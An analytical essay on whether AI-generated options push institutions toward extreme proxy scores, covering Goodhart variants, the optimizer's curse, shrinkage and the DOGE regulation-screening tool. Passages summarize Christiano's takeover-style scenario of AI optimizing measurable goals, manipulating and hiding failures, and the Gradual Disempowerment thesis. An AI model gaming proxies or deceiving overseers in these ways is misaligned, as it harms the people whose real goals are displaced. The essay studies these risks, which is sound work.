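# Whether AI-widened search pushes institutional choices into the region where measures stop tracking goals

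## What is the claim about AI, search and extreme choices?

Firms and public bodies often score their options and adopt the one that scores highest. A city with money for one road scheme, for example, might forecast how much travel time each proposal would save and build the scheme with the largest forecast. If its engineers can design and model ten schemes, the city builds the best of ten. Suppose an AI system then proposes thousands of routes, junction layouts and signal timings and runs each through the same forecasting model. The city now builds the best of 10,000, and the winning forecast is almost certainly larger. Some researchers in AI safety and machine learning suspect that the actual results could still get worse, because a measure is least trustworthy at very high scores.

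The *goal* is what the institution wants from a choice, which here is something like easier movement around the city for the next thirty years. Institutions usually observe it late or never. The *proxy* is the measurable score they use to rank options instead, here the forecast of time saved. *Search width*, written n, is the number of distinct options they score before choosing one, so the city has gone from n = 10 to n = 10,000. The *selection ratio* is the number of options adopted divided by the number scored. It has fallen from one in ten to one in ten thousand, and a smaller ratio means a more extreme selection. If 9,990 of the new schemes only shift a traffic light by a few yards, they are barely distinct, and the city has hardly widened its search.

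### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. This looser version covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Garrabrant had proposed the list in an earlier post, and Manheim then helped him turn it into a paper, according to *New paper* (2018), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research group.

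- *Regressional Goodhart*: a proxy contains error, so choosing the top score also selects for error. The choice disappoints, but may still be the best bet.
- *Extremal Goodhart*: selection reaches scores at which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal Goodhart*: the institution intervenes, and its own intervention breaks the link. A regulator who sites windmills with a wind-speed model may build so many that the windmills change the wind.
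- *Adversarial Goodhart*: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure and spoil it.

The claim about AI depends on distinguishing the regressional and extremal variants. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, and the institution accepts only options whose proxy clears some threshold. Raising the threshold lets in more noise, but it also raises the expected value of the goal, though by less than the scores suggest. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's original post, argues that this hardly deserves the name Goodhart. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, but if a seven-foot player is on average better than a shorter one, height is as good a measure at the top of the range as anywhere else. A city facing only this problem should search as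 widely as it can and discount the winning forecast. An argument that wider search does harm needs a stronger effect, usually the extremal variant.

### How extremal Goodhart works

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, someone learns the relation between proxy and goal from ordinary cases and settles on a model that is too simple. The model works well enough for those cases, but selection then moves the choice into a region where the part it left out matters. Their machine-learning example is a curve fitted with only the lower powers of a variable, because the higher powers contribute little over the observed range, even though they dominate far outside it.

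In an invented example, the city's model forecasts that a scheme will save the average resident x hours a year, but the true saving, after extra drivers have filled the new road, is x − 0.02x². A scheme with a forecast of 5 hours really saves 4.5, a gap that would be too small for any traffic survey to detect. The real saving peaks at 12.5 hours, when the forecast is 25. A scheme with a forecast of 40 hours saves only 8, the same as one with a forecast of 10, and a scheme with a forecast of 50 saves nothing. Past the peak, optimizing the proxy (the forecast) further reduces the goal (the real saving), which is called *overoptimization*.

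In a *change of regime*, the relation between the proxy and the goal is itself different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant model the goal as the proxy plus one quantity up to some boundary, and the proxy plus a different quantity beyond it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so that measured wind speed no longer predicts damage as it did in weaker winds. Another is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. For the city, the boundary might be the point at which the time saved starts to change where people live. A small saving leaves them in the same homes, but a very large one might persuade many of them to move farther out and spend the saved hours on longer commutes.

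The two forms differ in what more data could do. If the model is insufficient, the missing curve is already faintly present in the ordinary cases, and better measurement or a richer model might reveal it. But after a change of regime, the city could understand every road it has ever built and still be wrong about the next one, so a good record of past forecasts offers little reassurance.

Neither form guarantees a bad outcome. The formula for a change of regime doesn't fix the direction of the change, so the proxy might understate the goal beyond the boundary. A choice well past the peak can also still improve on what came before. In the invented numbers, the scheme with the 40-hour forecast saves 8 hours, which is less than the 12.5 available but more than the 4.5 an ordinary scheme saves. The city would do worse than the ordinary scheme only if it chose a forecast above 45. In *Against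 Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy article, Neth calls the shortfall against the best feasible outcome *ideal proxy loss* and the shortfall against the status quo *actual proxy loss*. Showing that wide search causes ideal proxy loss does not settle whether an institution should go back to searching narrowly.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, with the kind of evidence that bears on each step, the argument is this:

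1. **AI widens search.** Institutions that use it score many more distinct options before they choose. Counts would settle this: how many designs, job candidates, drafts or trading rules an organization examined before it took up AI, and how many afterwards.
2. **Institutions choose by proxy.** They adopt the top-scoring option or one close to it. The relevant evidence is their decision rules, along with records of how often managers depart from a ranking.
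3. **The winner's score therefore rises.** This is mainly a matter of probability, since the best of many draws tends to beat the best of a few, by a margin that depends on how much the options vary.
4. **At such scores proxy and goal separate.** Mathematical models give conditions under which this happens. Experiments with AI systems show it under controlled conditions, and fields that searched widely before the current AI systems, such as trading, offer a record of what followed.
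5. **Nothing later in the process corrects this.** Budgets, engineering and law might rule out the strangest options, and so might *sign-off*, a human's formal approval or rejection of an option before it takes effect. Studies of how reviewers treat machine recommendations bear directly on this step.

If all five hold, institutions that search with AI will more often adopt options that score superbly and serve their goals badly.

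The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from a higher score to an extreme one. Suppose the city has already built schemes with forecasts of up to 30 hours, and the best of the 10,000 has a forecast of 28. That is well above the winning score in a typical year, but the city's engineers have seen how such schemes turn out and have had a chance to correct the forecasting model. The argument holds only if the winner falls outside the range in which people have checked the proxy against the goal. How large n must be for that to happen will vary between institutions, and for some it may never happen.

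The most technical question is whether the proxy and the goal separate at high scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which the answer depends on how often very large values occur in the goal and in the proxy's error. Harder selection keeps improving the outcome when the goal has the heavier tail, meaning that very large values are more common in the goal than in the error. When the error has the heavier tail, harder selection first becomes useless and then harmful, because the top scores increasingly belong to options with enormous errors. The claim therefore cannot be true of proxies in general, and judging whether it holds for a particular proxy requires some knowledge of that proxy's errors. The controlled evidence comes largely from *reward models*, which developers train on preference judgments to score an AI system's outputs. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*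 describes such proxies as often necessary and warns against optimizing them too much.

### Why the AI needs no intentions

Unlike many arguments about dangerous AI, this one does not assume a system that wants something its makers did not intend. The city could get the same top-ranked road scheme from a system that generated schemes at random and sorted them in a spreadsheet, or from a large enough staff of honest clerks. The result depends only on how many options the institution scored, how it scored them, and how the proxy's error behaves at the top of the range. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point when they say that the regressional and extremal variants require selection pressure but no intervention by the regulator. An AI system that does exactly what its operators ask therefore does not prevent the problem, because they ask for the highest score.

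The argument therefore differs from the complaint that people game their targets. If district engineers learn that funding depends on forecasts and feed flattering traffic counts into the model, that is adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more heavily social decisions rely on an indicator, the more people corrupt it. Audits and keeping the formula secret help against gaming, but secrecy does nothing about a forecast that fails at the extremes, because that failure doesn't come from people reacting to it.

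This limits what we can learn from the best-known Goodhart stories. In one, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, colonial officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Teachers who drill pupils for a test are also responding to a reward. Such cases show that incentives distort measures, but they are not evidence that an honest ranking goes wrong when it gets longer. The mechanisms do mix in practice, because an agent who knows the measure can deliberately steer the selection toward extremes where the measure is unreliable. A list of 10,000 candidates presumably gives a vendor with a stake in the result more room to do this than a list of ten.

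### Who has made related arguments

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Neth quotes, gave an early statement of the claim. Russell observed that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extremes, and that people may care a great deal about one of those others. The extremes he describes are in the variables the proxy omits. For example, the forecast for a road scheme might look quite ordinary even though the scheme puts a motorway through every park in the city.

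In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) wrote that easily measured goals already have an advantage over hard-to-measure ones, including inside institutions, and that machine learning will widen the gap by letting people try huge numbers of strategies and "search over massive spaces of possible actions". For example, he distinguishes reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and expects law enforcement that optimizes for lower reported crime to suppress complaints and hide its failures. He expects people to notice such problems for a time, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for human reasoning and itself comes to depend on trial and error toward some measurable objective.

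Christiano offers this as a forecast, without data, and it covers more than extremal Goodhart, since much of the harm he describes comes from manipulation and deception. One commentary on his essay has the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, so he should not be cited for the view that a mere sorting machine is enough. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates his first scenario as easy-to-measure goals "optimized well past the point when they correlated with what we actually want". It doubts that this is likely enough to worry about, though it calls none of the objections decisive.

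In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that too much efficiency makes things worse, which he called the strong version of Goodhart's law. He drew this from overfitting, in which a system trained on a proxy for long enough often stops improving on the real objective and then gets worse at it, sometimes ending below where it started. He suggested that schools, markets and governments behave similarly as they get better at pursuing their measures. For institutions this is reasoning by analogy, and he allowed that his social examples might be facile. He also acknowledged that in machine learning, making a model much larger often removes the damage. He thought it would be a terrible idea to try the equivalent on institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals, but the exception shows that more optimizing power is not always harmful, even in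 machine learning.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger claim, that incremental progress in AI could lead humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently. Its fourth core claim is the closest to the argument about search. To the extent that these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow the rewards more effectively and move outcomes further from what people want. The paper's discussion of culture describes a search in which AI systems explore possible cultural artifacts and optimize for engagement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues hold that the process needs no deliberate or agentic action by AIs, only individuals and institutions that follow local incentives. But the main mechanism they propose is that AI removes societal systems' need for human labor and cooperation,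 which they think is largely why those systems have served people. That could happen without any widening of search, and a city could choose its roads badly from 10,000 options without its citizens losing any power.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the phrase "Goodhart's Collapse" to describe metrics decoupling from intent as AI agents act, and it emphasizes the agents' speed more than the number of options they compare. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios, counting Kulveit and colleagues among those who assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. The argument about search doesn't need that assumption, because it would apply even to a city that bought one AI system, never upgraded it, and used it every year to rank 10,000 roads.

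## How far has AI widened the options institutions consider?

AI has made it much easier to produce and score options, and experiments have measured how well it does both. There is far less evidence that firms and public bodies now compare more options before they choose. The largest figures come from the US government, where officials planned to process about 200,000 federal regulations with an AI tool, but that plan involved very little selection. And when a language model (an AI system that writes text) produces thousands of ideas, most of them may be repeats.

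### Generating, scoring and refining

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) cites standard estimates that one new product idea from corporate brainstorming costs tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time, travel and overheads. A language model supplies one more idea for almost nothing, excluding the cost of checking it. But search width (n) is the number of options an institution scores, so if a manager asks for 1,000 ideas and reads only the first 20, n = 20.

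Faster scoring can widen a search even when nobody generates new options. Suppose an employer receives 3,000 applications and has time to read 200. Software that scores every application raises the number considered, n, from 200 to 3,000.

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) tested the quality of such scores on 138 business plans from a startup competition, which venture capitalists and angel investors had already judged. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored the plans on the same ten criteria, and its scores correlated with the investors' at 0.52. The model's average score also agreed with the investors' average more closely than individual investors agreed with one another, though this comparison favors the model because averaging removes noise. Agreement was strongest on the plans' financials (0.57) and weakest on innovativeness (0.21).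 The weak agreement on innovativeness is a little worrying for wide searches, which will presumably turn up more unusual plans than narrow ones.

Later work on AI scoring is fairly encouraging, within limits. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) reports that Doshi and colleagues found a model's individual evaluations of business strategies were often inconsistent and biased, but its aggregated rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Each score costs so little that aggregating many is affordable. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes a study in which AI evaluations distinguished ventures that went on to raise funds from those that did not. Raising funds is only a proxy for building a good business, so the study tested one proxy against another.

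A system can instead refine one option by repeatedly revising it and keeping each revision only if it raises the score. An advertiser could put a single slogan through 500 rounds. Each round adds a scored option, and because each gain builds on the last, the final slogan may reach a score that 500 independent slogans would rarely reach. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that a firm could do something similar in product design, testing a design on hundreds of simulated customers and using their feedback to improve it. They name no firm that has done so.

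### Better options without a wider search

An AI system can write good strategies without anyone searching more widely. In the other half of their study, Csaszar and colleagues took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European startup accelerator, gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's statement of the problem, and had it write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing who or what had written them. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the entrepreneurs' versions. All of the advantage came from the five plans that the accelerator had rejected. For the five it had accepted, the AI and entrepreneur versions scored about the same.

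The researchers compared one AI plan with one human plan for each problem, so the result concerns the quality of a typical AI plan and involves no increase in n. They also describe a wider search, in which a company launching a product uses AI to generate and evaluate hundreds of ideas and managers choose from the top of the list. This is almost exactly the procedure that the argument about extreme choices is about. But the example is hypothetical, and they give no count of the options a real company considered before or after it adopted AI.

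Terwiesch and colleagues tested conditions closer to a real product search. They compared ideas from students on a product design course with ideas from GPT-4, all for products that would cost college students less than $50. They measured quality by asking potential customers whether they would buy the products. The AI ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. Better writing does not seem to explain this, since having AI rephrase the students' ideas made no meaningful difference to their scores.

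Purchase intent is a proxy for what a firm wants, presumably profitable sales, and the AI ideas averaged higher scores on it. A firm that replaced its employees' 100 ideas with a model's 100 would therefore probably adopt a higher-scoring product without widening its search. So the third premise of the argument, that the winner's score rises, could hold where the first premise fails.

Terwiesch and colleagues also give a reason to generate as many ideas as possible. They argue that only the best idea matters in innovation, and that bad ideas do no harm because the firm can discard them. I accept this for visibly bad ideas, but it assumes that someone can tell which ideas are bad. If the score stops identifying bad ideas at the top of its range, the firm may choose one.

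### Nominal and effective width

The *nominal width* of a search is the number of options on the list. Its *effective width* is roughly the number that differ enough for their scores to vary independently. The city with 10,000 road schemes, most of which only move a traffic light, has a search with a large nominal width and a small effective one. The same is true of a drug-screening library full of variants on one molecule.

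Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, measured how many of a language model's ideas were distinct. They had the model produce 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics, planning to rank them and keep the best. They converted each idea into a numerical representation of its meaning and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000, or 5 percent, were distinct. That total depends on the cutoff, so the trend matters more. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off, so generating 8,000 would probably have added very few.

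Terwiesch and colleagues compared models from several vendors and found that the more recent ones generate more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Combining ideas from different vendors' models increased variety, as did giving a model randomly assigned personas or design constraints. Having people identify unmet needs and AI propose solutions worked particularly well. As the researchers increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, coverage of the space of possible products kept growing and came close to that of human ideas. Some areas that people had explored remained hard for the models to reach.

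This suggests that the ceiling depends heavily on how an institution runs the search, but it does not overturn the earlier result, because the tasks and measures differ and the list stopped at 1,000. *Nova* (2024) also provides evidence that the search method matters, since a system that alternated between planning and searching for new material produced 3.4 times as many unique novel research ideas as one without those steps.

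A set of ideas can also be narrow without containing duplicates. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. They then sorted the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap each addressed and the kind of method it proposed.

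Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas, depending on the model, started from a need to link separate literatures or bodies of evidence, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. On a scale from 0 (every idea falls into one kind of gap) to 1 (ideas are spread evenly across all seven kinds), the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76. In both model families that Chen and colleagues tested at two stated sizes, the larger model spread its ideas slightly less evenly than the smaller one.

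The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though, because thousands of research teams wrote the human papers, while each set of AI ideas came from a single model. A company that adopts AI is replacing or supplementing something closer to a committee of ten, whose ideas may also be fairly repetitive.

Duplication weakens the argument about extreme choices, since 4,000 ideas that include only 200 distinct ones give the institution far fewer chances of an extreme score. But ideas with similar wording can still score differently. For example, two tax schemes that differ only in their starting date might produce very different revenue forecasts. A system that refines options to raise their scores could exploit such differences, so a count of distinct texts may understate how far it has searched.

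### The tool for screening federal regulations

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body set up to cut government, had built an AI tool to find regulations to eliminate. According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, DOGE planned to analyze roughly 200,000 regulations and expected about 100,000 of them to be candidates for removal. PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List* reported that, under the plan, the cuts would come mainly from the tool, with some staff feedback.

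The Department of Housing and Urban Development had already used DOGE's AI tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. DOGE also claimed that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reported.

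The selection here is mild despite the large numbers. Marking 100,000 of 200,000 rules for removal gives a selection ratio of one half, the same as a city that builds five of its ten proposed road schemes. If someone ranked all the rules by how removable they seemed, the last one to make the list would be about average in removability. The city that builds one scheme out of 10,000 selects a share 5,000 times smaller.

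The tool assesses sections of rules one at a time and does not really rank them. According to DOGE's instructions to HUD staff, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), it checks each section against the underlying statute and nine criteria, such as whether the section merely repeats the statute or seems to cost private parties more than it benefits the public. It then recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it. Its recommendation for one section does not depend on how many others it examines, so doubling the number of sections would not make any selected one more extreme.

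The number of mistakes grows with coverage. If the tool wrongly marked 2 percent of those 100,000 rules for deletion (an invented rate), agencies would have 2,000 bad deletions to catch. That could do a great deal of damage, but it would be ordinary error on a large scale, which can happen even if the proxy doesn't fail at high scores.

### Who reviews the tool's recommendations

DOGE's instructions leave the final decision to HUD's staff, but they make deletion the default. Staff receive a spreadsheet with one row for each section of regulation. A policy reviewer who agrees that a section can be deleted selects "agree" and doesn't need to give reasons. A reviewer who wants to keep a section that the tool would delete should write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, while deleting a section that the tool would keep takes about one sentence.

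Policy leads and lawyers then sign off on each section. The spreadsheet has columns for recording these sign-offs, but only for the department's own tracking, and the AI application does not use them when it drafts the documents. Lawyers edit the drafts before they go to the White House office that reviews regulations. For rules that go out for public comment, the software also groups the comments into arguments, and staff choose which belong in the final rule.

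It is unclear how far HUD has put this into practice. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* cites a source familiar with the documents as saying they do not show whether the department has written or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool.

Across the government, the published totals are far below the original goal of 100,000. In July 2026 the administration planned to eliminate 702 rules and had completed 752 other rollbacks since the previous October, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. Together these are about 1.5 percent of the goal, though the units may not match, since one action can remove many sections. The article does not attribute any of the cuts to the AI tool.

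The same plan contains a choice that looks much more extreme, the repeal of a 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The repeal accounts for most of the administration's projected savings, which *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) puts at $1.5 trillion, up from a record $211.8 billion the year before. Critics objected that the projections do not fully count the benefits of environmental, safety and consumer rules. If the argument is right, a very wide search should turn up options like this one, which score extremely well on a measure that leaves out much of what matters. But the finding underpinned the climate policies of two presidents, so noticing it did not require screening 200,000 rules.

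### Wider search or faster search?

DOGE promoted its tool mainly for its speed. Agencies had 60 days to list rules to delete, and many missed the deadline. In its presentation, DOGE promised that the tool would finish the job in a few weeks and estimated that it would cut the time needed to analyze more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour baseline was "wildly incorrect", because such reviews often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

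Speed can still widen a search. An agency that never had time to read all its rules might now examine every one. Under a House bill from January 2026, an AI tool would flag redundant and outdated rules every year, and each agency would decide what to do about them, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review*. But the tool would review existing rules. It would not generate and compare thousands of alternative ways to regulate a power plant, which is closer to what the city does with its roads.

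Announced plans are also a poor guide to what agencies do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has described its workload as uniquely well suited to AI, and its 2025 AI inventory lists 82 items, including pilots and retired projects. Many current uses are tasks such as scheduling, comparing documents and answering technical support questions. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that practical adoption is "much more aspirational than real".

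For companies, the missing evidence is a count of how many distinct options managers scored for comparable decisions before and after they adopted AI. Neither Csaszar and colleagues nor Terwiesch and colleagues set out to count this. A firm that used to compare ten product ideas in a month might now compare a thousand, or it might compare the same ten faster. The low cost of generating another idea gives it a reason to try the thousand, but the clearest example of a search that wide is the one Terwiesch's team ran themselves.

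## How much does the top-scoring option improve as more are considered?

If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 10 options should score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two-thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of the average. Considering a thousand times as many options therefore makes the winner's expected lead over the average only about two and a half times as large. The table gives the expected best of n independent scores and a common approximation.

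| Options scored (n) | Expected best score, in standard deviations above average | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The approximation comes from how quickly high scores become rare. The chance that a normally distributed score exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of n scores should lie near the level that only one option in n exceeds, and setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n). This is somewhat too high because it leaves out a factor that makes high scores rarer still, but it shows how slowly the best score grows. Doubling √(2 ln n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

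Because the top score grows so slowly as options are added, duplicates harm a search less than one might expect. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's test, only about 200 of 4,000 ideas were distinct. The best of 4,000 independent scores should be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 about 2.7, so losing 95 percent of the ideas removes only about a quarter of the gain.

The same arithmetic helps with the weak step in the argument, from a higher score to an extreme one. Suppose a city has built one road scheme a year for 50 years, each the best of ten. It has scored 500 schemes in all, and the highest scorer must have won in its year, so the city has built it and seen how it turned out. The best of 500 scores averages 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the city now searches 10,000 schemes of the same general kind, the winner has about a 95 percent chance of beating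 that record, but on average by less than one standard deviation. That is a fairly modest step beyond the city's experience, though a newer institution would take a larger one.

### How much of the gain is real?

As an invented example, suppose the true savings of the city's possible schemes average 10 hours a year per resident, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The forecasting model adds an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of 2 hours. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add when quantities are independent, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 hours. The highest of ten forecasts should be about 1.54 × 2.83 ≈ 4.4 hours above average, or 14.4 hours.

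On average, half of that 4.4 is real, because the true saving and the error have the same spread and so contribute equally to a high forecast. The winner should actually save 12.2 hours.

| Schemes scored (n) | Winning forecast (hours) | Expected actual saving (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.9 | 15.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.8 | 16.9 |

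However many schemes are considered, the promised gain over an average scheme is twice the actual gain. In standard deviations of the goal, the actual gain is 0.71 times the expected best score in the first table, or about 1.1 for ten schemes, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.4 for a million.

When the two spreads differ, the goal's share of a high score is its share of the variance:

expected goal = average + k × (proxy − average), where k = goal variance ÷ (goal variance + error variance).

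To derive this, we write the proxy as G + E, where G is the goal and E is the error, both measured from their averages. We then choose the fraction k so that the leftover, G − k(G + E), is uncorrelated with the proxy. Because G and E are independent, the covariance of the leftover with the proxy is Var(G) − k[Var(G) + Var(E)], which is zero when k = Var(G) ÷ [Var(G) + Var(E)]. For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so the leftover averages zero whatever the proxy's value. The best estimate of G is therefore k times the proxy.

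The pseudonymous blogger titotal ran a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, and the results match the formula. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved and the errors had one of 50, which makes k = 0.8. The formula predicts that the estimate for the top-ranked charity will be 1 ÷ 0.8 times its true value, or 25 percent too high. Over 10,000 runs, the overestimate was around 25 percent.

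Since k doesn't depend on n, the winner's expected goal value rises whenever the search widens, and so does the gap between the forecast and the result. This is pure regressional Goodhart, and in this model the city's only reason to stop widening the search is the cost of scoring more schemes. The same holds for repeated selection when luck is normally distributed. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms, replacing the worst-performing 10 percent with newcomers in each period. The share of highly skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but a long-tailed distribution reversed the trend.

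The formula also shows when a better measure is worth more than a wider search. The winner's expected gain on the goal, in standard deviations, is its expected score on the proxy multiplied by the correlation between proxy and goal. In the study by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, GPT-3.5's scores for business plans correlated at 0.52 with investors' scores. If that correlation held over the whole range, the plan that GPT-3.5 scored highest among 1,000 would be expected to rate about 1.7 standard deviations above average with investors. If investors read ten plans themselves, the one they scored highest would be expected to rate about 1.5 above average.

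### The optimizer's curse

The shortfall doesn't require normal distributions or carelessness. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an institution that takes its estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect that option to fall short of its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through the proof, which compares the scheme the city picks with the scheme that is truly best. The picked scheme's forecast is at least as high as the best scheme's, and its actual saving is no higher. So the picked scheme's actual saving minus its forecast can be no larger than the same difference for the best scheme, which averages zero because the forecast is unbiased. The picked scheme's actual saving therefore falls short of its forecast on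 average, unless the city is certain to pick the best scheme.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, there are three options, all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At three units apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original paper gave much smaller disappointments for the separated options, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of a simulation error. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed the error.

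Disappointment is greatest in this example when the three options are equally good, which is also when the choice matters least. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the related point in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse is that a naive estimate of the result will be too optimistic, not that the optimizer decides badly.

Harrison and March described this kind of disappointment in 1984, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, and Smith and Winkler credit them. A city's roads would fall short of their forecasts year after year even if every engineer were honest, and the shortfall would grow if the city bought a system that let it compare more schemes. The shortfall alone therefore doesn't show that engineers are inflating the numbers, though some may be.

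In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study experiments that compare versions of a product or policy, and separate overestimating the winner from failing to choose the best option. They measure how far the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value and how far it exceeds the true value of the best available option. The difference between these two overestimates is the regret, which is the value lost by not adopting the best option. For example, if the winner's estimate is 17, its true value is 13 and the best available value is 14, the overestimates are 4 and 3 and the regret is 1. In their simulations, choosing by uncorrected estimates worked well whenever the options really differed, even where those estimates predicted the winner's performance poorly.

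Optimistic forecasts can still cause bad decisions if the city compares the winner with something outside the search. Suppose every scheme costs so much that it must save at least 18 hours to be worth building. After scoring ten schemes, the city typically sees a best forecast of 14.4 hours and rightly builds nothing. After scoring 10,000, it typically sees a best forecast of 20.9 hours, builds the scheme and saves only 15.4. The wider search found a better scheme but left the city worse off, because the city didn't discount the forecast before comparing it with the cost. So wider search always helps when choosing among schemes, but when deciding whether to build one at all, it is only sure to help if the city discounts the forecast accurately.

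### Correcting the forecast

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the institution first estimates how much the options' true values are likely to vary, then combines this with each option's estimate and ranks the options by the resulting expected values. For normal errors this is the shrinkage formula above, which would lower the forecast from 20.9 hours to 15.4. The average surprise is then zero, however many options the institution scored.

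That guarantee holds only if the initial view is right, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out, and a mistake in that view leads to a larger error when the search is wider. Suppose the city thinks its forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 1 hour when it is really 2. It will use k = 0.8 where it should use 0.5. Its corrected forecast for the top-scoring scheme will still be about 1.3 hours too high with ten schemes, and about 3.3 hours too high with 10,000.

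Online experiments make the right discount relatively easy to estimate. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply shrinkage to product tests because test results often overstate the effects of the changes that companies choose to launch. *SAGE* (2026), which describes AI agents searching for better prompts, uses a version of shrinkage that estimates the spread of true effects from the candidates' test results. Each candidate's test has a known standard error, so the researchers can separate real variation from noise. They found more noise than real variation, so the corrections were substantial.

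A city with forecasts for 10,000 road schemes can calculate their total spread very precisely, but it can't tell how much of that spread is error unless it knows how earlier roads turned out. Scoring another 10,000 schemes would not help. Institutions that rarely learn how their choices turned out will have to guess how much to discount the top score.

A second estimate avoids some of this difficulty. If another team estimates the winning scheme's saving, and its errors are unrelated to the first team's, its estimate will be unbiased even though the scheme was picked from 10,000 for its high forecast. The second team needs to study only that scheme. But if both teams rely on the same projection of population growth, they share any error in it, and the second estimate will be too high as well.

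### When some scores are less reliable than others

Shrinking every forecast toward the average by the same fraction doesn't change which scheme ranks first. If one scheme's forecast is 8 hours above average and another's is 4, halving both leaves the first ahead. But if some forecasts are more reliable than others, the correct fractions differ, and the order can change.

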